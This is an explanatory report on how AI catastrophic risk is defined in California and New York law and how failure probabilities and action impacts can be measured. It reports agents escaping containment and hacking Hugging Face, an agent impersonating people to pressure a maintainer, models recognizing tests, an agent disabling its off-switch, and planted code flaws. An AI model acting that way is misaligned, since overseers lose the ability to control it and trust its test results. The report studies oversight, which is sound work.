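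That harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The law excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

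New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version is an amendment signed this year, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and specifies that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. A scare that cut a company's market value by $2 billion would therefore not count.

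In both laws, the definition determines what developers must plan for and report, but neither law prohibits the catastrophe itself. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and send summaries to the state of the risks from using models internally. These duties are management-based, and each developer chooses its own capability thresholds.

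The definition also affects which events a developer must report as critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- tampering with or theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that results in death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

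California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Both require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Under the RAISE Act, New York can fine a large developer for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow its own framework, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company whose model contributed to 60 deaths could therefore comply fully with the Act, although other laws might make it pay. The Act also has a small element of authorization, since a large developer cannot legally operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement.

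### A poisoned water supply and a million small thefts

Suppose an unsupervised agent breaks into a water company's control system and changes the chemical dosing, seriously injuring 70 customers. This fits the state definition well, because the model carried out a cyberattack without oversight and injured more than 50 people in a single incident. The definition also requires the risk to be foreseeable, and the developer might argue that it wasn't. But if the agent had escaped its developer's control, even one injury would make the event reportable.

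Now suppose that criminals around the world use the same model to write scam messages. Over 18 months, a million victims lose an average of $1,500 each. The total is $1.5 billion, well above the property threshold, but the definition probably doesn't cover it. The losses come from many separate frauds, and the law requires a single incident. The criminals also read the replies and choose whom to pursue, so the model isn't acting without meaningful human oversight.

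Meta's framework comes closer to covering this case, because one of its cyber outcomes is large losses from scams that AI has made cheaper to run at scale. A legislature could do something similar by counting all losses from one model over a year. But models with more users would then reach the threshold more easily, and officials would have to separate the model's contribution from fraud that would have happened anyway. The single-incident condition avoids that work but excludes harm spread across many incidents.

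A different gap appeared in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met it. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth depends on whether deception by the model materially increased catastrophic risk, which is much harder to determine than whether a hack took place.

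In December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would reduce the casualty threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The threshold had already changed from more than 100 casualties in the draft of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025. By comparison, the UK's National Risk Register uses "catastrophic" for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cause tens of billions of pounds of damage.

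These numbers serve different purposes, which is a reason not to look for one correct figure. A low threshold suits incident reports, because regulators learn from small failures before a large one happens. It would be a poor guide to which risks need the most demanding safeguards, since almost any widely used product could contribute to a single death. Lowering the casualty figure alone wouldn't cover a hack that injured nobody, but AB 1 would separately require companies to disclose such incidents.

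### Red lines

Some researchers would avoid the question of size by prohibiting certain conduct outright. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and other members of its council on AI, distinguishes between unacceptable uses and behaviours. Red lines on uses restrict people, as the EU's limits on AI video surveillance do, while red lines on behaviours restrict the AI system itself, even when a user asks for help with something legitimate. For example, an agent must not spy on someone through a webcam, however useful the pictures would be.

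The proposed behavioural red lines include breaking into computer systems, self-replicating, physically attacking people and impersonating a human. The Hugging Face attack would clearly have crossed the first, without any need to count victims or estimate damage. The agent in AISI's test that used invented identities to press a software maintainer would probably have crossed the last. In both cases, a regulator could act before anyone suffered a serious loss.

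Red lines can be defined precisely because most of them prohibit an action rather than its result, which makes them closer to authorization than to control by consequence. Like other authorization rules, they don't prevent harm from permitted actions. They wouldn't stop a million small frauds, for example, unless the model itself did something prohibited, such as pretending to be human.

Russell and colleagues think a good red line should be clear, obviously justified and valid everywhere, and they acknowledge that some of their examples don't meet these criteria. Whether a model has given advice on weapons of mass destruction depends partly on the user's intent and knowledge. The same explanation of a chemical reaction might be useless to a professor but give someone else the step they were missing. Defamation and discrimination have different legal definitions in different countries.

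A red line is also less absolute in practice than it looks. The proposal calls for high-confidence guarantees from developers before deployment, ideally formal proofs. Without a proof, a developer can only report how often the behaviour occurred in tests. If a model broke into no systems in 1,000 trials, the regulator would still have to decide whether 1,000 trials were enough.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

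In the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, and companies must show that they meet the standard. Behrens and Özcan contrast this with AI, where developers have mostly governed themselves. In the California and New York laws, legislators defined how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but developers still decide which capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards are enough.

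Developers have a reasonable case for keeping those decisions, because they know their models best and fixed rules go out of date quickly. Meta rewrote its thresholds after 14 months, and California legislators want to revise SB 53 less than a year after it took effect.

But developers also profit from releasing models, and they compete with each other. The Frontier Model Forum found that in mid-2025 the frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all allowed for weaker safeguards if other companies went ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI's framework required the company to confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than its competitor. Even so, this makes the definition of acceptable risk depend on what rivals do, and the public has not chosen that definition. The Forum itself concludes that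 society, not developers alone, should decide how to weigh the risks of AI against its benefits.

Some legislators want the government to take over more of the decision. A second California bill, SB 27, would let the state limit how fast AI capabilities advance, and possibly how far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses it because he expects AI to begin improving itself soon, though he predicts some very good objections to its main provisions. British nuclear regulation is a less drastic model. Operators must reduce risks until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth, and the regulator judges each plant separately. This puts a public body in charge without requiring the same numerical limit for every plant, but it depends on officials who understand the technology well enough to challenge the operator.

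Legislators can decide how large a harm society will tolerate without being able to test a model, because that is a question of values. The acceptable likelihood of that harm is also partly a question of values, but on likelihood the state laws require only that a catastrophic risk be "foreseeable and material". For an AI developer in California, that could mean a risk of one in a hundred or one in a million, whereas an American reactor operator must meet a limit of one in 10,000 per year.

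## What would it take to measure the probability of a harmful outcome?

A limit of one in 10,000 is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. The most direct test is to run the system many times and count the failures. Dangerous failures are usually rare, so the count is often zero, and the tester then has to work out how strong that evidence is that the system meets the limit.

### Three divided by the number of trials

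Suppose an AI agent fails with probability *p* each time it attempts a task, and each trial is independent of the others. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

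*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A model that broke into no systems in 1,000 trials could still do so about three times in 1,000. That is the 95% upper limit on its failure rate, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs.

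Even a failure rate of one in a million can be too high for a widely used system. An agent that handles a billion tasks a day and fails at that rate fails about 1,000 times a day. To show that it fails less than once a day, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure, equal to three days of normal use. Test sets typically contain only hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

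A trial also counts as clean only if the tester would have noticed a failure. If the tester catches only half of all failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*. Missing files are easy to spot, but the surveyors might not learn that their timesheets were gone until they tried to send invoices, weeks after the test ended.

### Shared flaws and changing conditions

Trials of AI agents are rarely independent, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses and repeating a task mostly tests the same weakness again. Zhang and colleagues' thousands of runs all came from 44 documented cases, so they reveal much less about new situations than the same number of unrelated tasks would. A developer could generate three million trials from 300 templates and never include the situation that causes the failure.

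Shared weaknesses can also cause many failures to happen at once in real use. If a file-hosting company changes how its delete command works, every storage agent that relies on the old behaviour could destroy files on the same day. For an agent that performs a billion tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million could mean 1,000 failures every day, or almost three years without a failure and then a million at once. The second pattern would be much harder for customers and insurers to absorb.

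The 3/*n* limit also assumes that conditions stay the same after testing. But developers update their models, customers connect them to new tools, and attackers look for whatever the tests missed. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which even minor changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time.

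### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, propose certifying that an AI system's failure rate is below a set limit. A public authority would first choose the acceptable failure rate. They compare this to setting a speed limit, since any speed limit means tolerating some deaths. With the developer's help, the authority would also define the conditions that the certificate covers, such as how much glare a car's camera must handle. Both choices would be public before testing began, so a developer couldn't pick a limit to suit its results.

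The developer would then test the system. For a camera that has to recognize pedestrians, the method works like this:

1. Take a photograph that the system correctly labels "pedestrian", and make many random variations of it within the agreed conditions.
2. For each variation, record the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, and try to transform them mathematically if they don't.
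4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong label would score high enough to cause a failure.
5. Repeat this for many photographs, average the results, and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the average plus the margin is within the authority's limit. The fourth step distinguishes this method from counting failures. Near misses show how the scores are spread, so the developer can estimate the rate of a failure that never occurred in the test. The tester needs the system's confidence scores but not its code or internal workings, so the method would suit a regulator who has no access to the code or internal workings.

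Researchers have compared the method with exact calculations on small networks of about 300 artificial neurons, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. The estimates came within 1% of the exact probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours. Another test used language models given text with random typing errors. The method estimated that the models would answer consistently 94.44% and 93.94% of the time, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. However, the method's formal guarantee holds only if the scores follow a bell curve, which they often don't in tests of this kind.

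Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic emergency brake, to which they apply aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. The example is a proof of concept, and they don't report a failure rate for any real brake. The earlier tests don't show that the method would work at that limit. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small for a system that fails 5% of the time, but it is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

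The margin for sampling error is a bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that gives an upper limit on how far an average is likely to be from the true value, and they acknowledge that it is very conservative. At 99% confidence, a margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 photographs, but a margin of one in a billion requires more than two quintillion. The certificate is therefore practical for modest limits but not for the limit in their own example.

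It also excludes deliberate attacks and conditions outside the agreed range. Random variations can miss a small but dangerous group of inputs, and a material update to the system requires a new certificate. These limits are tolerable for a brake, because engineers can describe the conditions its camera will operate in. An agent reads instructions, files and web pages, and nobody can describe all of those in advance.

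Providers may also find ways to pass a test without making their models safer. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) shows how they can do this by mixing models. Suppose a rule allows an agent to lose files in at most 1% of tasks and leak them in at most 1%. One model loses files in 0.1% of tasks and leaks them in 1.5%, and another has the reverse rates. Both break the rule, but if the provider picks between them at random for each task, the agent will lose files in 0.8% of tasks and leak them in 0.8%, and so pass, even though the total amount of harm is unchanged.

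Singh and colleagues prove that only under certain conditions can a regulator who sees just a system's results deter every non-compliant provider without driving out compliant ones. The main condition is that any mixture of failing results must also fail. A single limit on the average failure rate meets this condition, but a checklist of separate limits often doesn't. The proof therefore favours rules that set one overall limit on harm, although someone then has to weigh different harms against each other, such as deciding how many lost files are as bad as one leak.

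### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A model that almost always refuses a dangerous request may still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimate this probability for every request in a test set. They then examine how the highest probability grows as the set gets larger, and use that growth to forecast how the model will behave in wide use.

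The success rate of the most dangerous request rises in a regular pattern as the number of requests grows. In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 requests succeeds one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, the most dangerous of 10,000 requests will succeed about one time in 460, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about one time in 60. The developer can use this pattern to anticipate harmful outcomes even if the model refused every request in the test.

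The method fits this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record. Jones and colleagues tested it on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous request were that close, and 34% were too low.

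An error of a factor of ten is acceptable for a warning but too large for a legal limit, since the true probability could be one in 10,000 when the forecast is one in 100,000. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of a full set of usable instructions.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar forecast, which used 30% of 7,725 requests (309 harmful questions, each paraphrased 25 times) to predict the worst results among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the split was random, so nearly every question probably had paraphrases in both groups. This makes the task easier than predicting responses to new questions.

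Both forecasts require the test requests to resemble the real ones. That is a reasonable assumption for ordinary users, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will soon send requests unlike any in the test. The forecasts also predict only what a model will write, while harm also depends on whether a dangerous answer reaches someone able and willing to use it.

### Breaking an attack into steps

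Some harms are too rare or too dangerous to test. To confirm the American limit for reactor failures by direct observation, regulators would need 30,000 reactor-years without a failure, or 300 years with a fleet of 100 reactors. Nuclear engineers instead break a possible accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step, and combine the probabilities.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply this approach to AI. The study, led by the research group SaferAI, turns nine threat scenarios into estimates of annual damage in dollars. Each estimate multiplies four factors:

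expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In one scenario, criminal gangs of about ten people steal and encrypt the files of companies with 75 to 250 employees, then demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated the risk without AI. Their most likely figures were ten such gangs worldwide, each making 200 attempts a year, or 2,000 in total. They then estimated the chance that a gang would succeed at each step of an attack, assuming it had completed the step before.

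| Step | Chance of success | Attempts remaining out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through a vulnerable public system | 60% | 1,200 |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 600 |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 420 |
| Map the network | 85% | 357 |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 232 |
| Collect valuable files | 90% | 209 |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 188 |
| Copy the files out | 85% | 160 |
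| Encrypt the victim's files | 80% | 128 |
| Get the victim to pay | 30% | 38 |

On these figures, about 6% of attempts end with encrypted files and about 2% with a payment. If victims pay $100,000 on average, roughly what the gangs in the scenario hope for, they lose about $3.8 million a year in ransoms, plus the cost of recovery. This multiplication is a simplified illustration of the model. Murray and colleagues instead give each factor a range of possible values, draw from those ranges at random many times, and report the spread of the results.

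To add the effect of AI, the researchers used two sets of hacking tests, Cybench (40 security puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test problem. For example, an AI system that can exploit a difficult vulnerability might raise the chance of breaking in from 60% to 75%. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

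According to the models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in phishing by amateurs. Today's systems are much more capable, so those results are already out of date. The models can take new test scores into account, but only up to the hardest problem in the two sets.

Murray and colleagues argue that modeling the whole attack addresses a weakness of capability thresholds, which don't measure how much safeguards reduce the risk. Such a model could show, for instance, that a safeguard that halves the number of attackers reduces the risk more than one that makes the break-in slightly harder.

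### A tenfold disagreement

The ransomware estimates are very uncertain even before accounting for AI. The researchers' low and high estimates are one and 40 for the number of gangs, and 75 and 500 for the attempts each gang makes per year. Multiplying the low estimates gives 75 attempts a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 20,000.

The estimate of ten gangs is the product of several guesses. The researchers started with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from larger criminal organizations. They assumed that roughly a third were the right size, that 40% of those groups attacked companies of this kind, that 40% of that subset both stole and encrypted files, and that 29% of those broke in through a software vulnerability. Better data may not exist, because gangs don't publish their staffing or their failed attacks.

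The experts also disagreed about AI, much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over the chance of success at each step. Their estimates of quantities diverged further as the test problems got harder. One expert apparently overlooked the estimate without AI and gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

Only nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and they assessed only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the risk model combined these estimates, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with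 Claude's. In two of the nine scenarios, the results showed AI reducing the risk, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to the way Claude estimated its ranges.

They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but defend publishing them because experts can then see which factor they disagree about, which they couldn't see from labels like "high risk". They also point out that nuclear safety has long relied on expert judgement. But nuclear engineers can check many of their estimates against records of failed pumps and valves, and no such data connect a score on a hacking test to the number of ransomware gangs. Experiments comparing attackers with and without AI would help, but they are expensive, and no one could realistically run one on a government's espionage service.

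This uncertainty makes a limit on expected damage difficult to enforce. If credible estimates run from $10 million to $100 million a year and the limit is $50 million, whoever chooses the experts decides whether the developer passes. Estimates of how much a safeguard reduces the risk are more reliable, because an error in the number of gangs affects the estimates with and without the safeguard equally and largely cancels out. A rule requiring developers to cut a risk by half would therefore be easier to apply than a dollar limit, but it wouldn't establish that the remaining risk was acceptable.

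### Can anyone calculate the risk of something new?

This kind of model includes only the scenarios its builders thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that an entirely new type of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach. Adding up the listed scenarios, whether there are nine or 900, gives only the risk from those attacks, and the total risk could be far higher.

Fry goes further, arguing that some AI harms are incalculable. Drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, Fry describes the technologies behind these harms as presenting deep uncertainty instead of risk. Technical researchers share part of this concern. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the technology changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form, and that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models.

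The argument is strongest for catastrophes with no precedent and much weaker for common harms. A company that sells storage agents to 300,000 customers can count how many of them lose data in a year, and if none do, the 3/*n* limit puts the rate below one in 100,000. The company doesn't need a list of the ways its agent might destroy files, because the count includes losses from causes that nobody foresaw. Risk models can cover rare harms, but only those with known causes. Neither method covers rare harms with unknown causes, which include the disasters that worry many AI researchers most.

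A developer who releases a model has in effect judged the risk to be low enough. Levy and Perl think it is more honest to state that judgement as a number that others can challenge. But a number based on guesswork looks more reliable than it is. A wide range is a reasonable compromise if the regulator acts on its upper end, although for a new kind of catastrophe the upper end may be so high that no model would be approved.

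Fry also objects that calculations of risk carry hidden judgements about whose interests matter. Murray and colleagues' study, for example, measures all harm in dollars for simplicity, even though cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm and deaths. An attack on a clinic that treats poor patients might count for very little in such a model. This is a good reason to measure several kinds of harm, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are meaningless.

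### Models that recognize tests

Every method that relies on testing assumes that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that AI undermines this assumption. Developers compete on published tests, so their models improve at the tests without necessarily becoming safer. Firms in other industries have gamed official tests too, but a model may learn to behave differently under test conditions without anyone intending it.

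According to Gasser and colleagues, there is now direct evidence that the most advanced models can become aware that someone is evaluating them and detect the purpose of the evaluation. A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, and a cautious model might also suspect a test during real work.

But suppose a model always behaves well when it detects a test, and it detects nine tests out of ten. Only 300,000 of three million clean trials would then be evidence of how it normally behaves, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from one in a million to one in 100,000. If it detected every test, clean trials could not set any limit on its failure rate outside testing.

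More realistic tests would help for a time. Gasser and colleagues expect any test to lose its value eventually, so they recommend expiry dates for tests, several measures instead of a single score, and evaluators with different incentives. They also want regulators to check regularly whether test results still match what happens in real use. The data for that comparison are scarce. They cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release remains underdeveloped.

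They would go further and organize oversight around how people make decisions, because a fixed target stays in place even when it turns out to measure the wrong thing. This is a serious objection to requiring a score on a safety test, since a model can learn to pass the test without becoming safer. It is a weaker objection to a limit on actual harm. If investigators count lost archives honestly, the number falls only when customers lose fewer archives.

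Counting real harm also avoids the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested, because the model is doing real work. But someone has to be harmed before the count can rise. Regulators might accept that for lost files, especially if the vendor has to compensate its customers, but they couldn't wait for engineered pandemics to happen so that they could count them.

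## Can the impact of an AI system's actions be calculated in advance?

To prevent harm, an overseer might calculate an action's consequences before letting an agent carry it out. Researchers have tried scoring how much an action changes the world, calculating an upper limit on its chance of doing harm, and proving that a whole system stays within set bounds. Depending on the method, someone must know the state of the world, which outcomes count as harm, or what an action will lead to.

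### The do-nothing baseline

Impact measures come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly may forget to mention the vase in its path, and the robot will break the vase if that saves a second. Listing every object the robot must not break would take forever. An impact measure instead subtracts a general penalty for changing things:

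total reward = task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state)

Here *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much that counts against the task.

The obvious baseline for measuring an agent's impact is the state of the world when the agent started, but this can go wrong. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Because eating the sushi can't be undone, agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was.

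Another baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent left it alone. But in a second simulation, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt and then put it back, because the vase would have broken without its intervention. A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, solved both problems. The agent was penalized once for moving the vase, when it collected the reward, and gained nothing by putting it back.

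However, doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where a driver who does nothing crashes at the next bend. If impact is measured against that crash, spilling coffee over the seats counts as no impact.

### A box in a corridor

The other choice is how to measure the distance from the baseline. Suppose a corridor has four squares in a row, with a robot in square 1 and a box in square 2. The robot can push the box to the right but can't pull it or get past it. The box can be in square 2, 3 or 4, with the robot anywhere to its left, so there are six possible states.

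A simple measure, unreachability, considers only whether the robot can get back to the baseline state. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts how many states the robot has put out of reach:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *s*. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the robot can get to *s* and 0 if it can't. With doing nothing as the baseline, the corridor gives these penalties:

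| The robot's action | States it can still reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes the box one square | 5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Pushes the box two squares | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

The second push adds nothing to the unreachability penalty, which is already at its maximum after the first, but it triples the relative reachability penalty. If the task is to reach square 2, the robot has to push once, and only the relative reachability penalty discourages it from pushing again.

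In a similar test in the original experiments, the shortest route pushed a box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route left it movable. Agents with the unreachability penalty took the shortest route regardless of the baseline, while agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer one.

### Keeping other goals within reach

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Its method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it never has to pursue. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ is the best score the agent could still expect after a given action.

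penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(do nothing)|

scale = Σ *Q*ᵢ(do nothing)

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty/scale

Suppose the robot in the corridor has three extra goals, on which it could score 10, 8 and 10 if it does nothing and 0, 9 and 9 if it pushes the box. The changes of 10, 1 and 1 add up to a penalty of 12, and the scores for doing nothing add up to a scale of 28. With λ at 0.67, the value used in the experiments, the robot loses about 0.29 of a point for pushing the box.

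The second goal became easier, and the formula counts that as impact too. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

They tested the method in five small grids, each with one side effect to avoid.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
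|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. Their most surprising result was that as few as five random extra goals were enough. An agent that preserves its ability to do a few arbitrary things seems to preserve much else too.

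The agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its grid and used it to look nine steps ahead. A version without a model disabled the off-switch. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, and the two options looked almost the same because it could still disable the switch on the next step.

### A thousand files

Both measures are attractive because they work without a list of harms, but they require a full description of the world and a way to predict how it will change. A shared drive with 1,000 files, each either present or deleted, has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible states, and exact relative reachability compares every state with every other. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their exact formula is impractical beyond simple grids and suggest using a sample of representative states. Outside a simulation, the agent may not know which state it is in. *AI Agents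 Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) raises this objection to impact measures in general.

A second problem, which more computing power wouldn't solve, is that the penalty ignores how much the lost states matter. If the surveyors' agent permanently deletes one file, it halves the number of states it can still reach, so deleting an old promotional video gets the same penalty as deleting the only copy of the timesheets. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving more weight to the states people value, but someone would then have to say which files matter, and the designer would be back to writing a list of harms.

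### Impact measures for language-model agents

These experiments are now seven or eight years old, and their agents were limited to a small grid. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models. It replaces the extra goals with ratings from a panel of weaker AI models. The penalty is the total difference between the panel's ratings of a proposed action and its ratings of a cautious alternative, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty.

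The method adjusts λ after every action. With a target harm rate of 5% and the settings from the text-game experiments, each harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful action, so over time the harm rate settles at about one in 20.

In one text adventure game, an unrestricted agent committed avoidable ethical violations, such as theft or betrayal, at a rate of 21.5%. With a target of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9%, and the agent's game score fell only from 54 to 49. A test on 300 real programming problems was less encouraging. Half the time, the stronger agent had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in its most thorough solution. A 5% target held flawed solutions to 5.0%, but the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, barely above the 12.0% from always choosing the least ambitious solution.

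λ rises only after something has gone wrong, so the method no longer calculates impact in advance. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it needs a safe alternative action and reliable reports of harm, and that it suits frequent small failures better than rare catastrophes.

Other recent work addresses only whether an action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that looks for a series of actions that would reverse a proposed one, and *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared registry of how reversible each kind of tool call is. Checking reversibility is far easier than comparing 10³⁰⁰ states, but a check for reversibility alone would flag all the permanent deletions that the surveyors' manager asked for.

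*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that most research on the side effects of language-model agents consists of testing them. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, 11 models attempted 201 office tasks and made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. The test counts any change the user didn't authorize as a side effect, regardless of how much damage it does, so it measures breaches of permission more than impact.

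### The most worrying plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers how to estimate the risk of harm when several theories of the world fit the evidence and nobody knows which is correct. Averaging the theories' predictions could produce a low estimate even when the correct theory predicts a disaster. Using the highest estimate from any of the theories avoids underestimating the danger, as long as the correct theory is among them.

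In practice, some theories fit the evidence better than others. The method gives each theory a starting probability and updates it as evidence comes in, using Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory above it. The bound is:

P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ max P(harm | action, theory *i*), over all plausible theories *i*

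Bengio and colleagues prove that this holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times the starting probability of the true theory.

Suppose the surveyors' agent is considering whether to empty the temporary folder, and it began with three equally likely theories about what is there.

| Theory | Probability after looking at the evidence | Chance of losing business records |
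|---|---|---|
| Programs can rebuild everything in the folder | 70% | 1% |
| The folder holds records, but a nightly backup copies them | 25% | 5% |
| The folder holds the only timesheets | 5% | 90% |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 6.5%. If the manager tolerates a 10% risk, an agent that relies on the average will empty the folder. For 95% confidence in the bound, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. At α = 0.01, all three theories are plausible and the bound on the risk is 90%, so the agent leaves the folder alone.

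A less cautious manager could raise α to 0.1, which would exclude the timesheet theory, lower the bound to 5%, and allow the agent to go ahead. But the proof would support that bound with less than 70% confidence.

If nobody had thought of the timesheets, the highest remaining prediction would be 5%, while the true risk would still be 90%. More evidence couldn't correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies a theory's starting probability by how well it fits the evidence, and a theory nobody listed starts at zero and stays there. With enough independent observations, the agent would settle on whichever listed theory best predicts what it sees. That theory could describe the folder's size and file names perfectly and still be wrong about the backup.

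Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a simple gambling game with ten options and up to 25 turns, in which too large a payoff blew up the machine. Although the list of 1,024 theories always included the true one, an agent with a low α rejected almost every option and earned little. With a middling α, it did about as well as an agent that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Limiting the risk of each action can also leave a high risk over a whole job. If every action carried a 10% risk of harm, an agent that took 25 of them would cause harm 93% of the time.

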